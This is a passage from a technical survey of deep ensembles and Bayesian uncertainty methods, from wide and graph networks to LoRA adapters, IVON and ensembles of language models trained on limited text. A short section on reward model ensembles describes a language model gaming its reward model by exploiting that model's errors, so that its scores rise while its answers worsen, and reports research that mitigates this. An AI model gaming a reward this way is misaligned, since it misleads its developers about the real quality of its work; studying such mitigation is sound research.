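Disagreement on clothing halved, although these networks had not been trained on clothing and their predictions should have stayed as uncertain as before. Disagreement on digits fell even more, so ranking inputs by disagreement worked slightly better. A threshold set for small networks would fail for large ones, but the ranking would still work. The entropy of the averaged prediction ranked inputs a little better than disagreement did at every width.

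Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network is already an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units, so an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. The argument certainly holds for explicit ensembles. If ten groups of networks each average their own predictions, the group averages approach the same value as the groups grow, so the groups stop disagreeing even though the networks inside them still do.

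It remains a hypothesis for single networks. In support of it, Kirsch took one MNIST network 64 times the base width and learned ten masks, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten partial networks disagreed more on digits than ten separately trained networks of that width did (0.015 against 0.010), but less on clothing (0.086 against 0.114). Their accuracy was 98.19%, slightly below the full network's.

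### Ensembles on graphs

Networks in an ensemble can also agree because of their design rather than their size. A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the junctions of a road network, or about whole graphs, such as molecules. In each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets.

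They measure the gain by how much more probability an ensemble of five gives to the correct answers than a single network does, calculated as $e^{\mathrm{NLL}_1-\mathrm{NLL}_5}$. In classic image-recognition studies the gain is roughly 20%. On a data set of online workers, the graph ensemble lowered the NLL only from 0.371 to 0.367, a gain of 0.4%, and all the classification gains they report are below 1%. When the task was to predict numbers, the gain was typically about 5%, and the highest, about 14%, varied a lot between runs. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results, and the gains were no larger on two data sets with a deliberate distribution shift.

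The worst case was a data set of traffic speeds, where the task is to predict speeds at unmeasured points. The ensemble's NLL was 2.39, against 2.51 for one network and 1.37 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution everywhere. The networks were badly overconfident, and averaging them hardly changed that. A Bayesian graph network with variational inference reached 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs reached 0.98.

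On most of the regression sets, the small gains came from more accurate predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member, and this did almost as well as the full ensemble. On a set of molecules cut to 5% of its size to imitate a shortage of data, the ensemble was more accurate than one network but less well calibrated. The members had clearly different weights, since averaging the weights generally gave a worse network, yet they computed nearly the same function.

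Their explanation is that combining neighbouring values makes predictions smooth across the graph. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there, and smooth predictions cannot move far apart between them. If the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance of their predictions over all nodes is at most

$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

The roughness of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences across the graph's edges. The members' average roughness is at most $\rho$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the labels. The constant $\lambda_U$ is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. For example, if a single unlabelled node lies between two labelled neighbours with values 0 and 1, its smoothest prediction is 0.5, with a roughness of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and $\lambda_U$ is 2. If the members' average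 roughness is at most 0.6, their variance at that node is at most $0.1/2 = 0.05$.

The bound applies to predictions about nodes and does not account for how training proceeds. It is consistent with the largest gain, which came on a web-page data set where linked pages often have dissimilar values, so a good network cannot be smooth. Because the best of several training runs sometimes performed nearly as well as the whole ensemble, Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping only the run with the best validation score, so that prediction requires running only one network.

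## Bayesian methods and ensembles in large pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

Ensemble members also tend to agree when they start from the same trained weights, as most large networks now do. Developers pretrain a network on a vast general collection of text or images, and they or others then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task. Overfitting is a minor problem in pretraining but often a severe one in fine-tuning.

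A language model usually sees its pretraining text about once, so the loss on each batch, measured before the model updates on it, is a held-out loss, and the model has little chance to overfit particular passages. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that large pretrained models seem reasonably well calibrated without any Bayesian method, and that the benefits of Bayesian pretraining are unclear.

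Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, however, can raise a model's accuracy while worsening its NLL. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning. On a small version of Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions with two possible answers, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but also raised the NLL from 1.66 to 2.61, far above the 0.69 of a model that always gives each answer 50% probability. On mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy barely moved (50.2% to 51.3%), while the NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

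### Plex and averaging during pretraining

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested in *Plex* whether ensembling still helps after very large-scale pretraining. They started from a vision model and from T5, a language model. They used BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, in some of the later layers, and they replaced the last layer. The language model's new last layer was a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The vision model's new last layer modeled label noise that varies by input. The largest vision model had about 325 million parameters and was trained on up to four billion images, and the largest language model had about 880 million parameters.

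The calibration error on ordinary vision test sets was already below 2.5%, and the changes roughly halved it. Larger models and models trained on more images also did better on the combined score over 40 data sets. A model trained for four million steps on 300 million images, then shown ten labelled examples per class, classified 73.0% of ImageNet correctly. Four million more steps did not improve this, but with four billion images the model reached 74.6%.

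Each step up in model size took about four times as much computation, and one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. In the 2020 results on CIFAR-100, by contrast, splitting a large amount of computation among several networks worked better than using it all for one. The models trained on four billion images were still improving with more training, so they may have been in the range where a single network improves quickly as it gets larger.

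On ImageNet, Tran and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than in fine-tuning alone. Ordinary deep ensembles showed the same pattern. This is probably because networks that separate only at fine-tuning have less opportunity to become different from one another. The last-layer changes worked about as well when added only for fine-tuning as when used in both stages.

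### Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is a large comparison of variational inference, MC dropout, Laplace approximations and SWAG, each tested as a single network and as an ensemble. The data had real distribution shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and product reviews by new customers.

Ensembles of fine-tuned convolutional image classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks by a wide margin, even though every member started from the same pretrained weights and only the last layers had different random starts. DistilBERT, a small language model, was fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of reviews. On these tasks, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks and almost never better calibrated.

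Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the language models all ended in the same mode because they started from the same point. A shared starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because the image classifiers had one too. Short training does not explain it either, since the comment classifier received 84,000 updates and the wildlife classifier 97,000. All the language results come from one architecture, so the failure may be specific to it.

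Bayes by Backprop on the last layers was the most accurate method on both language tasks, though it is a mean-field method, the type that had done worst in many earlier comparisons. It did not improve calibration, and on the reviews it was significantly more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks and was underconfident on the reviews. Seligmann and colleagues also compared the methods' predictions with those from the published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for CIFAR-10. SWAG, MC dropout and an early version of the IVON optimiser all came closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions than a deep ensemble did.

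### LoRA and ensembles of adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model takes a great deal of memory, so many users train only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, then $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in $W_0$. Training begins with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model starts identical to the pretrained one. The seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 needs only about six million LoRA parameters, so a posterior over them is far easier to handle than one over all the weights.

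The simplest way to average predictions is a LoRA ensemble, in which several adapters train separately on the same fixed model. The gains are modest when all the adapters become overconfident on the same questions. If all three adapters in an ensemble give the right answer a probability of 0.001, the ensemble's log loss is 6.9. If one of them gives it 0.999 instead, the loss drops to 1.1.

### A Laplace approximation after fine-tuning

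Yang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian around one trained adapter:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the usual way.
2. Treat $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and approximate the curvature of each with Kronecker factors. One factor is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix. The method therefore keeps this factor in a low-rank form and builds it up as the data pass through.
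3. Choose the width of the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training data, or by minimising the NLL on held-out data.
4. Predict with the linearised network, drawing many sets of answer scores and averaging the resulting probabilities.

"Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models" fine-tuned Llama-2 on six question-answering sets with fewer than 10,000 training examples each. On small Winogrande, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 67.4%, a calibration error of 31.2% and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 3.15. An ensemble of three LoRA adapters improved these to 68.0%, 24.7% and 2.46. The Laplace approximation over all the LoRA weights barely changed accuracy (67.3%) but cut the calibration error to 2.1% and the NLL to 0.60. Applying it to only the last layer gave an NLL of 0.98.

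Most of that improvement comes from removing extreme confidence. A model with 67.3% accuracy that assigned 67.3% confidence to every answer would have an NLL of 0.63. The Laplace approximation does slightly better, so its confidence carries only a little information about which answers are right.

Temperature scaling reduces NLL nearly as much as Laplace. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to tune both methods, the NLL on small Winogrande was 2.75 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.68 with temperature scaling and 0.66 with Laplace. Across the six sets, Laplace's NLL was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than temperature scaling's. Laplace's practical advantage is that it can tune its prior without held-out data, which matters most when examples are scarce.

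### Learning the uncertainty during fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that uncertainty fitted after training depends too much on where training happened to end. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to LoRA and learns the mean and width of each random weight's distribution together. Of LoRA's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, only $A$ is random, because $B$ starts at zero and noise in both would make the model's outputs fluctuate wildly unless the noise in $B$ were tiny.

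Randomness in $A$ alone still produces correlated weights in the full matrix. Suppose the rank is 1, $B$ has entries 1 and 2, and an entry of $A$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The two updated weights then change by 0.5 and 1.0 on average, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the second change is always twice the first. A mean-field distribution on the full matrix could not represent this correlation.

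Training otherwise follows Bayes by Backprop, with a weighted divergence and Flipout's random sign changes. The main difference is that the method stores the standard deviations as the squares of the entries of a matrix $G$. Each step draws standard normal noise $E$ and sets $A = M + G^2 E$, multiplying entry by entry, where $M$ holds the means. Gradient descent updates $M$, $G$ and $B$ together.

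Writing the standard deviation as $G^2$ matters because fine-tuning is short. The divergence contains $-\log G^2$, whose gradient is $-2/G$, or −40 at $G = 0.05$, so a standard deviation that starts too small grows quickly. The formula in the original Bayes by Backprop gives a gradient of about −1 for small standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues compared methods on Llama-2, using the same settings for nearly all data sets. The table shows results for the small version of Winogrande and for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The ensemble has three adapters, and the sampling methods average ten predictions.

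| Method | Accuracy, Winogrande | ECE, Winogrande | NLL, Winogrande | Accuracy, ARC-Easy | ECE, ARC-Easy | NLL, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.0% | 29.8% | 3.17 | 85.7% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| MC dropout | 69.5% | 28.0% | 2.79 | 86.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.6% | 28.5% | 2.71 | 84.4% | 12.6% | 0.82 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.5% | 21.8% | 1.40 | 85.9% | 12.3% | 0.91 |
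| Laplace | 69.2% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 80.1% | 33.3% | 0.88 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 70.9% | 20.6% | 0.91 | 86.7% | 9.4% | 0.56 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 69.1% | 9.4% | 0.63 | 85.6% | 3.6% | 0.40 |

BLoB's mean weights gave the highest accuracy on four of the six datasets and a much lower NLL than ordinary LoRA, so the noise had acted as a regulariser during training. Averaging ten samples lowered the NLL further but slightly reduced accuracy.

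The Laplace results need caution because when Wang and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did far worse on ARC-Easy than Yang and colleagues had reported (an NLL of 0.49 and a calibration error of 5.4%). Either the method is sensitive to its settings or the two implementations differ in some important way.

The order changed under a larger shift, from elementary science to college chemistry. The LoRA ensemble had the lowest NLL, 1.28, against 1.35 for Laplace, 1.38 for BLoB and 1.56 for ordinary LoRA. Assigning 25% to each of the four options would give an NLL of 1.39, so none of these methods made the predictions very useful.

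### IVON, a variational optimiser

Bayes by Backprop and its relatives had never trained a large language model from scratch at a reasonable cost. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, did so with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It keeps a mean $m$ for every weight and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the loss, from which it computes the width $\sigma$:

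1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the batch loss there.
2. Estimate the curvature by
$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}.$$
3. Add $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ to their running averages $g$ and $h$. A small correction term keeps $h$ from making the variance negative.
4. Update the mean and the width, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ the weight decay and $\lambda$ usually the number of training examples:
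$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h+\delta)}}.$$

The second step estimates curvature without second derivatives. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 and its minimum at the mean $m$, and $\sigma = 0.1$. A draw 0.05 above the mean has a gradient of 0.2, which gives a curvature estimate of $0.2 \times 0.05 / 0.01 = 1$. Single estimates are noisy, but their average over many draws is $4\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 4$. With negligible weight decay, $\sigma$ would be 0.1 for 25 examples and 0.01 for 2,500.

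IVON and Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, take nearly the same time and memory because both compute one gradient per step and keep two running averages for each weight. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of its average squared value, whereas IVON divides it by an estimate of the curvature.

Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture on 49.2 billion tokens and compared IVON with AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay. IVON lowered perplexity, the exponential of the NLL, from 18.1 to 17.9 for the model with 125 million parameters, from 14.5 to 14.1 for the one with 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 for the one with 773 million, where the reduction in NLL was 0.03. IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower, so the gain could come from better optimisation rather than less overfitting. The comparison also favoured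 IVON a little, because its settings came from a search on a smaller model, while AdamW's came from earlier work. Averaging over samples lowered perplexity further only with more than eight samples.

The evidence about overfitting is clearer in image classification. The ImageNet network has 26 million parameters and the CIFAR-100 network has 11 million. SGD is ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

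| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | NLL, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 | 64.1% | 3.357 | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

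On ImageNet, the mean weights alone gave most of the improvement. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, they had a worse NLL than SGD, and only averaging corrected this. AdamW overfitted badly on CIFAR-100, so it is a weak baseline there.

On CIFAR-10, a single network trained with IVON had a worse negative log-likelihood (NLL) than a deep ensemble of five networks trained with SGD (0.219 against 0.198). An ensemble of five IVON networks reached 0.179, but its calibration error was higher than a single IVON network's (0.029 against 0.008).

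IVON also works on LoRA weights. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, report that it improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration error by 4.6% compared with AdamW on Llama-2. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports improvements of 1.3% and 5.4% on a Llama-3.2 model with three billion parameters. In that paper, IVON was also more accurate than other Bayesian LoRA methods and about as well calibrated.

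### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, but it can overfit to the reward model by exploiting that model's errors, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse.

An ensemble of reward models can score answers more cautiously, for example by using the lowest score that any member gives. If three members score one answer 8, 7 and 2 and another 5, 5 and 5, the first has the higher average, 5.7 against 5, but the cautious rule prefers the second. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that such rules greatly reduced the exploitation of errors in the reward models. With reinforcement learning, the rules worked best alongside a small penalty for moving away from the original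 language model.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles helped, and that they helped more when the members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some exploitation remained, because all the members shared certain errors.

### Transformers trained to imitate Bayesian inference

A prior-data fitted network performs Bayesian averaging in a single pass, without a distribution over its own weights. Its developers write a program that generates synthetic tables of data, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns to a label. They train the network to read a table's labelled rows and one unlabelled row, and to give the missing label a high probability. The expected negative log-likelihood is lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution under the prior defined by the program. For example,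 if the program drew a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and the table contained three flips, all heads, the best possible output for heads would be 4/5. The trained network then makes predictions on new, real tables.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found that such networks closely matched long sampling runs on tables for which a good reference could be computed. They then trained several copies of a network called TabICLv2 on separate synthetic data. The program that generates the data can produce unlimited tables, so overfitting should disappear, and the loss due to limited data did fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables. But the share of predictions on which two copies differed levelled off as the number of tables grew, falling only from 9.1% to 7.6% over the later part of the range.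 Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the copies disagree mostly on inputs that the program rarely generates, which add little to the training loss.

The table shows how much averaging improved the log probability of the right label, in percent, on 30 real classification data sets. Ensembles are compared with their average member, and averaging IVON's 64 samples is compared with using its mean weights.

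| Parameters | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 | 2.48 | 2.65 | −0.24 |
| 2 million | 2.89 | 0.65 | 2.56 | −0.04 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 | 0.44 | 2.82 | −0.14 |
| 9 million | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1.81 | −0.06 |

The ensembles had eight members, except for the largest model, which had four. If the gain follows the $1/n$ rule, eight members would have given the largest model about 2.0% at 1,000 rows, so the gain shrinks with model size, but less than the table suggests. IVON's samples beat its mean weights on tables of 1,000 rows, but by less as the networks grew. Sampling did not help on tables of 10,000 rows, far more than the 1,024 used in training. Noisy-gradient sampling started from the ensemble members improved on the ensemble by at most 0.42%.

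Hülskamp and colleagues also trained an ensemble of eight full-size networks of 27.5 million parameters each. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and 13 regression data sets. Its benchmark rating was 1,552, against 1,575 for the official single network, a difference within the margin of error. Each member trained for only 27.5% of the official number of steps, and training them in parallel took about 37% as long as training the official network. The ensemble still needs more computation, with about 2.2 times the official amount of training in total and eight networks to run for every prediction.

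### The dispute over Bayesian methods at scale

In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues argue that researchers focus on accuracy with large image and text datasets and neglect uncertainty, learning from changing data streams, choosing which data to label, and scientific problems with few examples. They acknowledge that current Bayesian methods are hard to scale and propose combining them with large pretrained models.

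The case against Bayesian methods starts from the fact that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Samplawski and colleagues saw this trend when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Winogrande training sets of increasing size. Bayesian methods scored better on uncertainty measures with the small sets, but all methods, Bayesian or not, converged to similar results as the sets grew.

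Their benchmark includes two newer methods that need fewer extra parameters than BLoB. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise of a single width to a trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest width that keeps accuracy on a reference data set within a set tolerance. ScalaBL learns a distribution over as many numbers as the adapter's rank, eight in these tests, and uses $A$ and $B$ to map them to the full weights.

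On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, temperature scaling was very competitive with both BLoB and the training-free method at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues note that fine-tuning can improve accuracy only slightly on many of the usual test sets. On the harder ARC questions, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian method can do little there except correct the model's confidence. They advise anyone who only needs a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

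Methods that average ten samples also take longer to make predictions, because they run the whole language model ten times even though only the small adapter changes. Laplace avoids the repeated passes, but in these tests its memory use during prediction grew much faster with model size than that of the other methods. Yang and colleagues reported an overhead of only 1% to 5%, but they measured it during fine-tuning, before the method computes the derivatives that linearised prediction requires.

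The strongest results for Bayesian methods came when the model chose its own training data. Starting from ten labelled examples, a Qwen3 vision-language model repeatedly picked ten more from a pool of questions asking which of four formulas matched a plotted curve. The Bayesian methods picked the examples on which their samples disagreed most, while the ordinary methods picked those with the most uncertain predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower NLL than the ordinary ones. ScalaBL did especially well, and a deep ensemble and the training-free method were also strong. Samplawski and Cobb worked on both the benchmark and ScalaBL, so an independent test of that ranking would be useful.

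## Language models trained on limited text, 2025 to 2026

A language model that trains on each passage about once has little chance to overfit, but developers may not have enough new text to keep training this way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. If that continues, extra computation can only go into larger models or repeated passes over the same text, and both lead to overfitting. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

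Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured their loss, as negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, on four million held-out tokens. The Chinchilla rule, which developers use to balance model size against data, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so this much text would suit a model with 10 million parameters.

### Weight decay thirty times stronger

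With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the training text at first lowered the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. With the best number of epochs for each model size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the held-out loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best held-out loss was 3.75.

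Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together for each size:

| Parameters | Epochs, usual weight decay | Epochs, tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

With strong weight decay, each step at the highest learning rate shrinks the weights of the 300-million-parameter model by 0.48%, compared with 0.03% under the usual weight decay. This corresponds only roughly to a much narrower Bayesian prior, because the AdamW optimiser shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. Under strong weight decay, the held-out loss fell slowly at first and quickly near the end, so comparing the runs halfway through training would have led to the wrong choice.

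With these settings the loss fell steadily as the models grew. It followed the curve

$$L(N) \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve puts the largest model at about 3.47 and a model of unlimited size at 3.43. Weight decay had to be tuned for each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's value for all of them, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

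### Ensembles with a lower limit

Next they trained deep ensembles of 300-million-parameter models and averaged the members' logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y)^{1/K}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y)^{1/K}.$$

Deep ensembles usually average the probabilities themselves, but the geometric version has a guarantee too. Taking logarithms gives

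$$-\log p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_k(y) + \log Z ,$$

and $Z$ is never above 1, so the ensemble's loss never exceeds the members' average. If two members give two possible tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), $Z$ is 0.894 and the ensemble's loss is 0.11 below the average, whichever token comes next.

The excess loss over the ensemble's limit fell roughly as $1/K$, as it had for image classifiers. An ensemble of three members, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The table separates the losses that Kim and colleagues measured from those they extrapolated.

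| Model | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, usual weight decay | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| Eight 300-million models, retuned as an ensemble | 3.32 | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million models | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, retuned as an ensemble | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
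| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The measured drop from 3.57 to 3.32 means that the right token gets about 28% more probability, as a geometric average.

The extrapolated figures are less certain. Repeating the single-model fit with other random seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02, and a curve fitted to four ensemble members was almost the same as one fitted to eight. But the figure of 3.17 comes from a curve fitted through the limits of other curves, and Kim and colleagues did not test how stable it is. They advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates. The ensemble's advantage over single models hardly depends on these estimates, because the eight models' measured loss of 3.32 is well below the 3.47 that the fitted curve gives for the largest single model.

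Ensemble members can also be too small. Even an ensemble of unlimited 150-million-parameter models would have a higher loss than the single-model limit of 3.43. This matches the image results of 2020, in which splitting a budget among too many models reduced accuracy.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. To compare methods across sizes, they fitted the loss on $D$ tokens as $A/D^{\alpha}+E$. The fits for all methods had nearly the same exponent, about 0.235, and nearly the same limit, about 1.9. Methods that differ only in $A$ have a constant ratio between the amounts of text they need for the same loss. At 200 million tokens, for example, the losses of 3.75 and 3.17 lie 1.83 and 1.25 above a limit of 1.92, so the ordinary method would need

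$$\left(\frac{1.83}{1.25}\right)^{1/0.235} \approx 5$$

times as much text to match the ensemble limit. Kim and colleagues' own estimate is 5.17. Without extrapolating to larger models or ensembles, the factor is 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and tuned weight decay, and 3.75 for an ensemble of five such models. The ensemble also answered 64.4% of questions correctly on average over three multiple-choice tests, against 60.7% for the single model.

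### Members that overfit

The members of the best ensembles were worse on their own. Halving the weight decay and doubling the epochs raised the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. If the excess falls exactly as $1/K$, the losses of the two ensembles are

$$3.34 + \frac{0.23}{K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.27 + \frac{0.44}{K},$$

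which are equal at three members. With eight members they are 3.37 and 3.32. The overfitted members gain 0.39 from averaging and the others gain 0.20, which more than makes up for the 0.14 by which overfitting worsened each member. Sollich and Krogh had found the same trade-off in linear models in 1995. The rule of half the weight decay and twice the epochs held at nearly every size that Kim and colleagues tried. The exception was the model with 1.4 billion parameters on the smallest text, where halving the weight decay did not help.

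Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested how far this holds outside language modelling. They trained ensembles of four or eight networks to classify photographs, small graphs, rows of tabular data and news stories. The weight decay that gave the lowest NLL fell as the ensemble grew on every task except the news stories, where it stayed the same. Choosing the weight decay for the whole ensemble gave modest gains. Error on the graphs fell from 19.2% to 18.5%, and NLL on the photographs fell from 0.129 to 0.127.

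Early stopping gave clearer results. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each network when its own held-out loss stopped improving with stopping all the networks together when the ensemble's held-out loss stopped improving. Under the second rule, the networks trained for longer and the ensemble had lower error and NLL on every task. The average member also made fewer mistakes, but its NLL and calibration generally got worse, as expected of an overfitted network. The second rule takes little extra computation when the members train in parallel, but they must all hold out the same examples. Choosing weight decay by the ensemble's loss requires training a whole ensemble for each candidate value.

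### One model trained on the output of eight

Distillation avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble by training a single network on the ensemble's output. Kim and colleagues had the eight 300-million-parameter models generate ten billion tokens of text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of 90% generated and 10% real text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. It needed only the usual weight decay of 0.1.

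The student is no larger than one of its teachers, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from capacity. A network with 300 million parameters can represent a much better model of the text than direct training produces, even with the best weight decay.

Mixing real text with the generated text was essential. Kim and colleagues distilled a single teacher with a loss of 3.71 into a new model of the same size. The student's loss was 4.07 when it was trained on generated text alone and 3.44 when it was trained on equal parts of real and generated text.

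The teachers trained for 32 epochs each and the student for the equivalent of 160. In total, this is about 26 times the 16 epochs used to train a single model, not counting the computation needed to generate ten billion tokens.

### Slowrun and q0

Q Labs, a research company, runs a public contest called *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in which entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computation, and the lowest held-out loss wins. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens (*NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026).

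In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, introduced a method that gets more from the same number of epochs. Independent training repeats the early stages for every member, so q0 collects many members from a few long runs, as a snapshot ensemble does:

1. Divide each run into cycles of two epochs. In each cycle the learning rate starts high and falls to 8% of its peak, while the weight decay rises from 70% of its peak to the full value.
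2. Save the weights at the end of each cycle as a snapshot, add a little random noise to them, and start the next cycle from there.
3. After eight cycles, use the previous snapshot as a teacher. The loss becomes
$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\bigr),$$
with $\alpha = 0.45$. Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on the text, and a temperature $T$ of 1.2 softens both sets of predictions in the second term.
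4. Choose a weight $w_i$ for each snapshot by minimising the loss of the combined prediction on about 132,000 held-out tokens,
$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t},$$
where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that snapshot $i$ gives to the right token at position $t$.

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, averaging snapshots lowers the loss more when they make up for each other's mistakes. Suppose two snapshots each give the right tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a third gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The third has the highest loss, 1.50 against 1.41. But averaging it with one of the others gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30 and a loss of 1.13, while averaging the first two leaves the loss at 1.41. When Mandal and colleagues used the learned weights to choose only eight snapshots, just two of them were among the eight best individually.

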